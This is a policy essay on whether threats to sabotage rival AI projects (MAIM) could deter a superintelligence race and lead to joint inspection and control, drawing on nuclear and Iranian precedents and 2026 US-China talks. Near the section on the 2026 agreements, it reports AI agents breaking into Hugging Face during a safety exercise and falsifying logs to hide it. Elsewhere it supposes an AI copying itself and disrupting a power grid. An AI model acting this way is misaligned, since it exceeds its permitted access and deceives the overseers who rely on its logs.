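According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which argues for securing American research against spies and saboteurs, the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab in the United States. If Chinese labs are harder to penetrate, the United States could have the better AI and also be the easier target. Public evidence does not settle this, because governments rarely reveal how deeply they have penetrated each other's networks. Mutual vulnerability might also be unwelcome in Washington. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI projects to remain vulnerable to a rival superpower, while *America's Superintelligence Project*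 treats that exposure as intolerable.

Mazarr thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If so, only nuclear powers could threaten destruction on that scale. He also argues that a country that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could then block the attack. The threat would therefore be weakest against the state advancing fastest, which is the one it is most important to stop.

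### Who has sabotaged whom

Hendrycks and his coauthors cite several cases in which the United States tried, or considered trying, to stop another country's nuclear program. In 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about stopping China from getting the bomb, possibly by force. Khrushchev was not interested. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack, and China held its first test the next month.

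Stuxnet, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed perhaps a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Iran could not do the same to American nuclear plants. American prosecutors later charged several Iranians with cyberattacks on dozens of American financial firms. Many observers took those attacks to be retaliation. In June 2025 American bombers struck Iran's enrichment sites, and Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar after giving warning.

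In each case, the country that attacked or considered attacking was much stronger than its target and already had the weapon it wanted to deny the other. By most accounts, the same was true of Israel in 1981. Attacks on a great power's atomic program are much rarer. The best-known is probably the February 1943 raid in which British-trained Norwegian commandos blew up equipment that was making heavy water for Germany, but Britain and Germany were already at war.

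Weaker states have sometimes deterred attack because they could do harm in return. Zvi notes that North Korea correctly gambled that nobody would escalate far enough to stop it from getting the bomb. Its artillery could reach Seoul long before it had a nuclear weapon.

These precedents mostly show a strong state deciding whether the risks of attacking a weaker one were acceptable. None shows two states holding back because each could wreck the other's project. The United States and China are probably much closer to equal in hacking than the United States and Iran, so mutual restraint between them is possible, but it would be new. The precedents are a better guide to what countries much weaker than both can expect.

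### What different states would get

The United States would give up the most under MAIM if it is as far ahead as its officials believe. It would lose the option of building superintelligence first and would have to leave its most valuable companies open to Chinese espionage. In return, it would avoid a Chinese monopoly and perhaps a war. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Mueller identifies three ways to avert an attack on an AI project: protecting the project, threatening to retaliate, and rewarding the rival for holding back. As a rich nuclear power, the United States can begin the first two without anyone's consent, so it has alternatives to MAIM.

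For China, MAIM is mostly insurance against a sudden American lead in AI. In Delaney's account, China would fear that an American superintelligence could remove the Communist Party from power or end China's status as a great power. He thinks the danger comes from the size of the gap between the two countries' AI, so China would be fairly safe if its AI stayed nearly as good as America's. A credible threat of sabotage would keep the gap from suddenly growing. But China would have to accept the same limit on its own projects, and it would still face the chip controls.

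The value of this insurance also depends on what superintelligence could do to a nuclear power. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even very advanced AI would not enable a reliable disarming strike or a perfect missile defence, so a nuclear-armed country would remain too dangerous to invade. If he is right, a Chinese or American monopoly on superintelligence would not threaten the other country with extinction, and each would have a weaker claim to self-defence when sabotaging a project that its makers can control. Mueller cautions that leaders act on their own beliefs and may not accept Fearon's argument.

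Uruguay has neither frontier AI nor strong cyber forces, but if an American or Chinese system escaped control, Uruguayans would be in as much danger as anyone. Fearon's argument also gives them little reassurance about a monopoly, because Uruguay has no nuclear weapons. By Hendrycks and Khoja's reasoning, Uruguay has at least as good a claim to self-defence as China, but it has no means of acting on it.

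Uruguay would benefit, without contributing anything, whenever a great power stopped a project that was about to escape control. But Uruguay and the great power would not always want to stop the same projects. In the earlier example, the project had a 50 percent chance of producing a superintelligence and the attack had a 2 percent chance of starting a nuclear war. If Uruguay cares only about avoiding a global catastrophe, it should want that attack when the makers have more than a 4 percent chance of losing control of the system. Below 4 percent, a rival that attacks because it fears a monopoly makes Uruguay less safe. Uruguay may dislike a monopoly too, since small countries do better when large ones compete for their support, but it would have no say in how the great powers weigh that against the risk of war.

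Hobson and Corry's worry about humanity securitization applies here, although they were not writing about MAIM. Everyone shares the danger of losing control, but the states that can sabotage a project would decide how much of that danger is acceptable and who gets the chips. Hendrycks and colleagues compare their rules on chips to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognised five nuclear powers and required its other members to forgo nuclear weapons. In exchange, the members without weapons were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members agreed to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. Uruguay joined on those terms, and it could reasonably ask for something similar before accepting rules on chips that other countries had written.

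## Can threats of sabotage lead to common control of AI?

Under common control of AI, states would agree on limits, check each other's compliance and be able to stop a project that broke the rules. If the great powers accepted this, countries with no AI projects of their own could have some say over dangerous ones. Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence an "organic pathway toward cooperation", although threatening to wreck a rival's datacenter looks like a poor way to begin cooperating. If they are right, it matters much less that each government would be acting out of fear for itself.

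A government that admits foreign inspectors may expose its companies' trade secrets, or reveal that it is further behind than its rival thought. While it can race freely and has some hope of winning, it has little reason to take those risks. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that states will adopt verification quickly without a strong reason, and they think deterrence provides one. If foreign spies have already penetrated a country's labs, and its datacenters could lose power at any time, its government has less to lose by admitting inspectors. Inspections would also let it show that a project is harmless.

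If a state broke an agreement reached under threat of sabotage, the others could protest, impose sanctions or resume their own work, and they could also disable its AI project.

Inspection would in turn make the threat more credible. In the earlier invented example, the rival had about a 73 percent chance of sabotaging the project, just short of the 75 percent needed to deter a government that considered only its own nation. If inspections raised the rival's chance of noticing the project from 90 to 98 percent, its chance of sabotaging the project would rise to about 79 percent, and the government would hold back.

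None of this requires anyone to accept humanity as the referent object. Sears judged states by whether they did enough about the danger, so a joint halt reached for selfish reasons could still meet his standard. It would fit poorly with his explanation, though, because he thought fear of a rival usually prevents common restraint.

### How the standoff would end

Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to a "more verifiably stable deterrence regime". MAIM's simplest form needs no new treaty. Later, chips might report their location and AIs might inspect datacenters. These methods would supplement spying and sabotage, so the threat of sabotage would remain even under an agreement.

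Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that wealth from ordinary uses of AI will give governments more to gain from trade, and that tensions will ease. States could then jointly carry out an intelligence recursion, the activity that had once justified sabotage. They would proceed slowly, under multilateral supervision and with a low tolerance for risk, and would negotiate how to divide the benefits. This outcome has more in common with Baruch's plan than with mutual assured destruction, which included no plan for ending the standoff.

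The last step would be the hardest to enforce. Until a superintelligence exists, a state that dislikes how the work is going can threaten to disable the datacenter. Once it exists, the system might be able to block such an attack, and whoever commanded it would then no longer need other states' consent. States would therefore have to agree, while they could still stop the project, on who commands the system and who benefits from it. Small countries would also have to secure a place in the negotiations, since "multilateral" could mean three governments or nearly two hundred.

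Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) also connect security between rivals to a goal that all people share. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, they argue that humanity can benefit from AI only if people keep meaningful agency alongside it, and that creating the conditions for this requires enough stability among competing states. On this view, a government can pursue national security and human survival together. Their argument supports stability but leaves open whether threats of sabotage would produce it.

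### What the standoff would need in order to last

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* sets a demanding condition for a regime based on sabotage. States must be able to detect and stop dangerous work in less than a rival's "breakout time", the time the rival needs to advance secretly from the permitted level of AI to a dangerous one. A government that needs six months to find a project and three more to disable it would be in time if breakout takes a year, but too late if it takes six months.

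Breakout times will probably shrink as algorithms improve. Suppose training a dangerous system now takes 100,000 chips running for a year, and inspectors watch every site with at least that many. If researchers halve the number of chips needed each year, about 6,000 will be enough after four years, and the inspectors will have far more buildings to watch. The survey suggests that states could lengthen breakout times again by dismantling datacenters and chip factories. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the great naval powers scrapped existing warships. States might even have to delete AIs capable of automating AI research, although it would be very difficult to verify that nobody had kept a copy.

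Sabotage may also get harder the more it is used, because each attack shows the victim a weakness to repair. A state could eventually run out of methods, a concern that *Against racing to AGI* emphasizes. A well-funded project might use its own AIs to find and fix bugs, and tighten physical security and surveillance until hackers and insiders could do little damage. Rivals could then stop it only with missiles, which Hendrycks regards as almost unnecessary. The article notes that even in wars between states with strong cyber forces, few cyberattacks have had very large effects. A government that believed, perhaps wrongly, that its rival was training a dangerous system at a protected site would have to choose between a missile strike and doing nothing.

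A standoff can therefore fail if rivals can no longer see each other's projects or can no longer sabotage them safely. Inspections help much more with the first problem than the second. States would need to agree early not to hide or fortify projects, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests tracking the location of all AI chips and banning datacenters in bunkers or submarines. With all these changes, according to the paper, the regime would look much like an Off Switch, its term for the technical, legal and institutional means for states to jointly halt dangerous AI work whenever they choose.

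This partly supports Hendrycks and Khoja, because common control needs the same concessions that would make a standoff safer. But states would have to make those concessions to keep the standoff stable, so they would need to cooperate a good deal before deterrence had led to much cooperation.

The survey's ratings are less encouraging, with threats of sabotage carrying a high danger of war and a medium danger of losing control of AI. It rates both dangers as low under an Off Switch followed by a halt and high under a national American race to superintelligence, so sabotage rates better than racing. The ratings are the judgment of two MIRI researchers who favour a halt, and they assume that states have built the Off Switch. A fairer comparison would multiply the Off Switch's benefits by the chance that states build it.

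*Against racing to AGI* treats deterrence and cooperation as alternatives to racing that might work together. Deterrence could gain time, and cooperation could help people make better use of each year. Suppose researchers would have four years to make superintelligence safe if states raced, and six under deterrence. If the hostility that came with deterrence halved the pace of safety research, those six years would produce only as much research as three years of racing. In this example, deterrence helps only if it slows the research by less than a third.

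The article does not settle which effect would be larger, so it calls cooperation robustly promising and leaves open whether deterrence is worth trying. It also lists cooperative work that needs no threat, such as developing safety techniques together, preventing severe misuse and agreeing on minimal standards for how AIs should behave. Governments could start on this work before the argument over sabotage is settled. Enforcement is a harder problem for advocates of cooperation. The article finds few concrete proposals for punishing a state that breaks an agreement. It resorts to severe economic sanctions, which a government might accept in order to get a superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja do offer an answer to the enforcement problem.

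### When fear of the rival gets in the way

Even a stable standoff might not protect people from AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that even if the United States and China could convincingly promise not to seek dominance, both might still rush toward superintelligence to make money, and either could lose control of it. If inspections were meant only to reassure a rival, inspectors would check whether a project could produce a decisive lead. To protect everybody, they would also have to check whether the developers could control the system, even if every government had an equally advanced one.

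Hendrycks and Khoja want to deter recursion partly because it could lead to a loss of control, so their red line covers some of this danger. It would not cover a company that reached superintelligence with humans still involved in the research, and a rival government confident it could keep up might see no reason to object.

Preparing for sabotage could also make governments misread accidents. Suppose an AI in a Chinese datacenter starts copying itself to other machines and disrupts a power grid. The Chinese government might conclude that AI is harder to control than it had thought, and become more willing to accept joint limits. But if it had spent years expecting American sabotage, it might blame American hackers instead. American officials could deny this, but they would also deny it if it were true. The accident would then make the two states more afraid of each other when it should have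 warned them about the technology. An inspection agreement could reduce this danger by letting experts from both sides examine the system, if they found the cause before either side retaliated.

Inspections could also help saboteurs, because inspectors may need to know where a datacenter's power comes from and how its software works to check that it complies with the rules. MAIM's supporters can accept this, since MAIM relies on projects staying vulnerable. A defence ministry whose main task is to protect the country from its rival probably won't, and the more seriously it takes the threat of sabotage, the more it will want to keep inspectors out. The AI inspectors that Hendrycks suggests would ease the problem if both governments trusted them.

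Sears expected fear of a rival to drive governments away from inspection, while Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to drive them toward inspection as long as each side can damage the other's project.

### What nuclear weapons and Iran suggest

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably the best example of rivals who relied on deterrence and still agreed on a system of inspection. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. Nine countries have them today. The American and Soviet governments submitted identical drafts of the treaty in 1967, five years after the Cuban missile crisis. Both wanted to keep the bomb from other countries, and the Soviet Union was especially worried about West Germany.

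Deterrence also made it easier for Japan and West Germany to do without nuclear weapons, because the United States promised to defend them with its own. In the 1970s, when South Korea and Taiwan were working toward a bomb, the United States could use their dependence on its protection to make them stop. Shared interest and considerable pressure produced more restraint than many people had expected.

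But the treaty required inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. The important precedent for MAIM would be great powers admitting inspectors to their own most valuable programs, which took much longer. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests, partly because the Soviets offered two or three inspections a year and the Americans wanted at least seven. They banned only the tests they could detect from a distance. The 1972 agreements, including the ABM Treaty, relied on satellites to check compliance. The two countries did not begin regular inspections of each other's missile sites until after the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, which came 38 years after the first Soviet bomb. By then the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, badly wanted to end the arms race.

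AI inspection could develop faster than nuclear inspection did, since governments now have decades of experience with verification. It would probably have to if a recursion could begin within a few years. Progress can also be reversed. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear arsenals, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

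Mutual deterrence does not explain why common control failed in 1946, when only one side had the bomb. Deterrence may have made it harder to try again, though nobody can test what would have happened without it. States have lived under nuclear deterrence for generations and limited the spread of nuclear weapons without ever putting them under common control.

That may be enough for nuclear weapons, since an unused bomb harms no one. But the danger from AI is most likely to come from the great powers' own projects, so an agreement that restrained everyone except the United States and China would leave most of it in place.

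Iran offers a more direct test of sabotage. The Stuxnet worm did not stop its nuclear program for long, and by 2013 Iran had installed roughly twice as many centrifuges as before the attack. In 2015 it accepted extensive inspections and strict limits on enrichment. The sabotage thus came before a cooperative agreement, but economic sanctions had done far more visible harm to Iran by then, and the agreement offered relief from them.

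Later attacks, which came after the United States left the agreement in 2018, had the opposite effect. In April 2021 an explosion, which most observers attributed to Israel, damaged the enrichment plant at Natanz. Within days Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent, much closer to weapons grade than before. After the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the international inspectors. These cases suggest that coercion is more likely to produce inspection when the target also gets something it wants, and that carrying out the threat can end inspection. Since Iran could not respond in kind, the cases are weaker evidence of what two equal rivals would do.

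Hendrycks and his coauthors include benefit-sharing only near the end of their plan. The Iranian case is a reason to offer some benefits at the beginning, perhaps by guaranteeing access to chips for countries that accept inspection.

### Dropping the threat or sharing it

A government discouraged by this record could stop threatening rival projects, or it could share with many other states the power to disable them.

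| Arrangement | Referent object | Means | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Each threatened state, and humanity if control fails | Threats of sabotage, with inspection later | States turn leverage over each other into joint rules |
| Resilient Equilibrium | Mainly the United States and China | Promises not to attack, intelligence, continued AI investment and resilience | Superintelligence arrives gradually and unevenly |
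| AGI Rideout | The United States | A resilient AI industry and ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces | Resilience and defences keep up with AI |
| Joint control with many holders of the off switch | All member states, and through them humanity | An international body controls computing power, and members can help disable it | Great powers give up control, and members use the switch responsibly |

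Mazarr designed Resilient Equilibrium as the reverse of MAIM. He argues that peace in the Cold War depended on guaranteed retaliation, whereas MAIM would make striking first a policy. The history of arms control partly supports him. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the 1972 agreements after both had missiles that could survive an attack, so neither had to negotiate in fear of losing its whole arsenal in a first strike.

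Mazarr recognises that promises alone would do little, because the United States and China trust each other too little. He wants to build on them with joint work against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also use its new capabilities with restraint, to show that it did not mean to subjugate anyone. He expects a long series of separate emergencies, including hostile use of AI and harm that AIs cause on their own. He would prepare for these with better cybersecurity, disaster recovery and work on controlling AI.

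His plan fits those dangers well, since bombing a rival's datacenter is no help against a terrorist with a pathogen. But the plan only works if each emergency is small enough to survive. If humans completely lost control of a superintelligence, recovery might be impossible. Dispersing AI systems and adding backups would protect them from foreign attack, but could make them harder to shut down when something went wrong. And a promise not to sabotage is hard to check, because the access that lets a spy monitor a project will often let a saboteur damage it.

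Frelinger and Mueller present AGI Rideout as a way to avoid strategic disaster, and say explicitly that it is not meant to win the race or restrict its pace. They also want to avoid disrupting American technological progress. Washington could easily adopt their plan because it would need neither Chinese consent nor limits on American companies. But the plan accepts whatever pace the companies choose, so it does not resolve the main concern of a country that fears losing control of AI.

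Dropping the threat of sabotage therefore doesn't remove the national framing. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes a similar case for resilience and risk management, calling them possible "levers of strategic advantage". He argues that nations compete over the benefits of AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption, so a careful country can do better than a fast one. This gives a self-interested government a reason to make its own AI safer without seeing its rival as the threat. The same government might still keep its best safety methods to itself, since a rival's accidents would improve its position, at least if they stayed inside the rival's borders.

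Putting humanity first doesn't remove the threat of force either. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, called for an international halt to large AI training runs. MIRI recalls in its essay on revising MAIM that the signatories were to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement broke its limits. That threat would rest on agreed rules and be meant to protect everyone, but a country that had never signed might see little difference between such a strike and a maiming attack.

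An international body that controlled the world's AI computing power could spread this authority more widely. Each member state would have some means of monitoring the body and disabling its machines, so no great power could take them over unopposed. Even a small state such as Uruguay would then have a say in whether to shut them down. It is hard to decide how many members should have to act together to do so. Suppose there are 20 members, each with an independent 2 percent chance per year of wrongly trying to shut everything down. If any one member can do it alone, the chance of a mistaken shutdown is about 33 percent a year. If three must act together, the chance falls below 1 percent, but one or two members that correctly spot a danger can no longer stop it. Real governments would also influence each other, so a rumour could lead several of them to make the same mistake at once.

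The great powers would have to accept all this while they could still choose to build superintelligence themselves. Some contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues consider traditional arms control ill-suited to AGI and propose an "AI cartel" that would separate military uses from civilian ones. A few leading states might accept a cartel much more readily than a switch in Montevideo, but they would also have less reason to listen to anyone outside it.

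## Have governments accepted the argument?

Whether any of these arrangements is possible depends on what governments believe about AI. A government can treat AI as a contest between nations, see loss of control as a danger to everyone, or adopt a declared policy of sabotaging rival projects. It can do any one of these without the others, but MAIM depends on the sabotage policy.

### How Americans described AI before the proposal

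In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) examined 25 speech acts about AI in the United States. They chose documents and public statements from sources with the power or expertise to influence how others saw AI, namely government bodies, technical and scientific organizations, CNN and The New York Times. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often each code appeared and which appeared together.

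Like Hobson and Corry, they distinguished threats from risks. Writers use threat language to name an adversary, stress urgency and justify exceptional measures, and risk language to call for precautions, usually through regulation. Two of the 25 texts used neither and treated AI as a matter of ordinary politics.

The emphasis of government texts varied considerably with the body that wrote them. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" accounted for about 20 percent of all codings and "militarization" for less than 2 percent. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "regulation" accounted for about 3 percent and "militarization" for about 11 percent. That report also mentioned China 696 times. In a 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service, "militarization" accounted for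 nearly 44 percent.

Most of the threat texts date from Trump's first term and most of the risk texts from Biden's. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells consider this pattern inconclusive because they had few documents to compare and a 2020 Trump order did not fit it well.

Scientists and technical organizations mostly described AI as a danger to humanity. Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement in 2023 that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class it as a threat-based macrosecuritization, although it names no adversary. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, by contrast, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted to protect the "free world", with the United States as its representative and China as the main rival.

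The most useful result for judging MAIM is how often codes appeared together. "Militarization" never appeared with "catastrophic", and "regulation" appeared with "adversary" only once, compared with 66 times with "risk". These texts therefore seldom discussed military rivalry alongside catastrophe, or regulation alongside enemies. To accept MAIM, officials would have to believe in both the catastrophe and the enemy.

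Twenty-five texts are too few to represent a government's position, and a national security commission will mention adversaries more often than an order on regulation, regardless of the president's views. The sample also includes nothing from the Chinese government.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells consider what happens when a government acts on fear of a rival, though they do not discuss MAIM. They think the effect on humanity depends less on whose survival the government invokes than on how it frames the threat and which measures it chooses. If Washington made AI companies guard their model weights against Chinese spies, that requirement would also keep the weights from terrorists. If states cared most about beating each other, one might launch a preemptive strike on another's datacenters. The two researchers present this as an extreme case of national securitization working against global security.

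Risk language could justify MAIM's inspections and its controls on model weights, much as it justifies inspections of aircraft factories. Sabotage is much harder to justify without an enemy. A government that accepted only the risk account might therefore adopt a large part of *Superintelligence Strategy* and leave out the deterrence.

The two researchers also suggest that states can act for national reasons first and cooperate later, citing biological weapons as a precedent. The United States gave up its program before the 1972 convention, but the Soviet Union cheated, so the precedent is better evidence that national motives can lead to a treaty than that they can make states comply with it.

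Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would prefer governments to manage AI through ordinary regulation, without routinely declaring it a security matter. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report on training and test results, and drug makers and airlines already must follow similar rules. They admit that this approach is difficult while the great powers distrust each other.

### Does fear of AI make governments more careful?

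A government may accept that AI is dangerous and still handle it carelessly. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that claims about an arms race and about existential risk have weakened safety standards in military AI. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry. In their view, AI companies and "AI safety" organizations have used both claims to decide for themselves how much harm is acceptable, a decision that belongs to democratic governments. They argue that armed forces then adopt AI systems that would fail established safety standards.

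Khlaaf and West compare this with the early nuclear industry. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Hiroshima bomb for the Manhattan Project, helped found the formal analysis of technological risk during the arms race with the Soviet Union. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he considered close to the risks people normally accept in daily life. He thought engineers in a democracy should estimate a risk and leave others to decide whether to accept it.

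Khlaaf and West also object to how the AI industry uses the word "safety". To a safety engineer, a safe system is one that does not harm people or its surroundings. In AI, "safety" often means alignment, which is roughly whether a system pursues the goals its developers intended. A model could do well on alignment tests and still misidentify targets too often for an army to rely on it. Khlaaf and West call the substitution of alignment for safety "safety revisionism" and expect it to harm the country it is supposed to protect, because adversaries could exploit the flaws in hastily adopted systems.

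The two claims Khlaaf and West criticise can lead to opposite policies, however. An official who believes only in the arms race has a reason to lower safety standards, while one who believes only in the danger of extinction has a reason to stop. Khlaaf and West's argument works best against someone who believes both and concludes that his own country must build superintelligence first, since he may then accept a few unreliable targeting systems. Hendrycks and colleagues believe both but conclude that nobody should race. They also want armed forces to adopt AI, though, and the same criticism could apply to that advice, depending on the tests the systems had to pass.

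Starr's limit would also rule out a project that carried a serious risk of extinction. A 1 percent chance of killing everyone within a year would give each person a 10,000 in a million risk of death, 100 times the limit. A regulator could refuse permission on that basis without declaring an emergency or naming an enemy. But somebody would have to estimate the chance of extinction, which Khlaaf and West regard as speculative. An American regulator also has no authority over a Chinese project.

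### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue shortly before Xi Jinping met Trump in Washington in September 2026. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was still rejecting guardrails in public. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after the summit, which would meet by November. The Chinese government called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

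The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, from ordinary chatbots to the kind of system that Hendrycks and colleagues fear. An American official who talks about the SI race has therefore not necessarily accepted their account of what superintelligence would do.

The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* gives a recent example, in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that unauthorized access by an autonomous agent was a likely trigger for a warning. He said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would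 then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant a warning.

A working channel could make a government less likely to blame its rival for an accident, provided that each side believed the other's explanation.

Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, gave more details of the plan in a speech on November 10, which The Straits Times covered in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Six days later the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries.

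Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that both leaders wanted people to take part in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details and was under pressure at home over a growing number of technology outages.

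It is unclear whether the dialogue itself held a formal round in Shenzhen. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the understanding on military AI, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reports that when a reporter asked Trump what minimal safety measures would involve, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions.

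The understanding also concerns a narrower kind of control than the one Hendrycks and colleagues worry about. It requires a person to take part in decisions about major military operations but does not limit research, so a country could comply with it and still begin an intelligence recursion.

Even in battle, the promise might achieve little. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to depend on a machine's recommendations unless governments clearly establish which decisions must remain human. An officer with 30 seconds to approve a list of targets takes part in the decision but can hardly check the list. Khlaaf and West would presumably add that governments need to say how reliable the machine must be.

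Sears's standard is whether states have done enough to reduce the danger, and these agreements fall far short of it. But they are more than the two governments had before, and modest agreements sometimes precede larger ones. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their crisis hotline in June 1963, a few weeks before they signed the partial ban on nuclear tests.

Neither government presented the safeguards as a reason to compete less. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports an interview in which Bessent said "We must stay ahead" and called American labs at the frontier the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump said "whoever wins SI wins". Their position differs greatly from MAIM because, although both men accepted the rivalry that MAIM assumes, neither described any need for the United States to hold back.

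### Who is asking for a slower pace?

The most direct appeals have come from people who build AI. In July 2026 AI workers published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". On November 22 Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal with two others and was by then Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay, "Superintelligence is Arriving". In the passages that VOA quotes, he finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are, and he wants AI researchers to leave the "default path".

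In those passages Wang speaks for humanity and names no rival state, whereas in March 2025 he and his coauthors addressed governments and relied on their fear of each other. He may still support deterrence, since a person can want states to deter each other and researchers to be more careful, and a Meta executive has more influence over researchers than over states.

Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. She accepts the danger to humanity as a reason for extraordinary measures, but one representative cannot authorize them alone. Trump has much more power to act, but he has said he opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology. He has also called it almost completely good, with "some bad elements" that people have to watch.

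After Shenzhen, Trump said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value, which suggests he sees safety as one good to weigh against others. Securitization theorists would call that ordinary politics, since a president who thought survival was at stake would probably not start with investors' losses.

### Has either government adopted sabotage as policy?

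In their reported remarks after the Shenzhen summit, Trump and Bessent discussed guardrails, competition and chips, and neither threatened to sabotage a Chinese AI project. China's Commerce Ministry made a trade threat that week, warning of countermeasures against the new chip limits, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

A few weeks of remarks are not enough to show whether either government has declared such a policy elsewhere. That would require a full search of both countries' military doctrines, strategy papers and official speeches, which would still miss anything one government had told the other in private.

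Either government could also be secretly preparing sabotage. Its hackers can look for weaknesses in a rival's datacenters without a doctrine, and it has good reason to keep their work quiet. But secret preparation deters a rival only if the rival suspects it. If American leaders expected China to disable an American project that got too far ahead, it would be strange for them to present a growing lead as the safest course, unless they thought they could defeat the attempt.

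### The attacks on datacenters

Since the proposal appeared, states have attacked datacenters only during the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. On March 1, drones struck two Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon confirmed the damage. The Uptime Institute, which studies datacenter reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of Amazon's size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

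Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because it hosted work for the American military. Amazon would not comment. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) similarly attributes the targeting to the American decision to give Gulf datacenters a military use. The stated aim was to hurt the American war effort, with no mention of slowing AI development.

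The drone attack showed that dividing a datacenter region into separate zones protects customers less against a deliberate attack than against independent failures. Amazon had divided its Emirati region into three zones with separate power and cooling, so that customers could carry on if one failed. If each zone had an independent 1 percent chance of failing on a given day, two or more would fail together on about three days in 10,000. But an attacker can choose to hit several zones on the same day, and the drones disabled two at once. In mid-September Amazon's datacenters in both countries were still offline, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

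This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view that large datacenters are hard to protect, at least when they stand above ground within range of a hostile army. It fits less well with the hope that such attacks would harm few people outside the project, since the March strikes disrupted several banks, two payment firms and a ride-hailing service across the Gulf. Trump has since said he will not let American companies build datacenters abroad. Sites in the United States would be much harder for Iranian drones to reach, but distance does little to prevent hacking.

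In July the Revolutionary Guards announced another attack on Amazon in Bahrain, this time with cruise missiles. They called it a response to American strikes on the construction site of a nuclear power plant, according to Sputnik's *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026). Both the attack and the reason for it are Iranian claims reported by a Russian state outlet, so they are weaker evidence than Amazon's own statement about March. At the top of MAIM's escalation ladder, a state threatens other assets to stop an AI project. If the claims are true, Iran did the reverse by hitting a datacenter to punish attacks on something else.

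The strike that most resembles a maiming attack took place in Tehran. Early on April 6, a bomb or missile hit Sharif University of Technology, one of Iran's leading universities, and damaged a center that trained AI models in Persian. Iranian media blamed the United States and Israel. Al Jazeera's *ضربة في قلب جامعة شريف بطهران* (2026) compares satellite images from March and June and shows clear damage to a campus building. The university's president, Masoud Tajrishi, said he believed the attackers did not want Iran to have AI.

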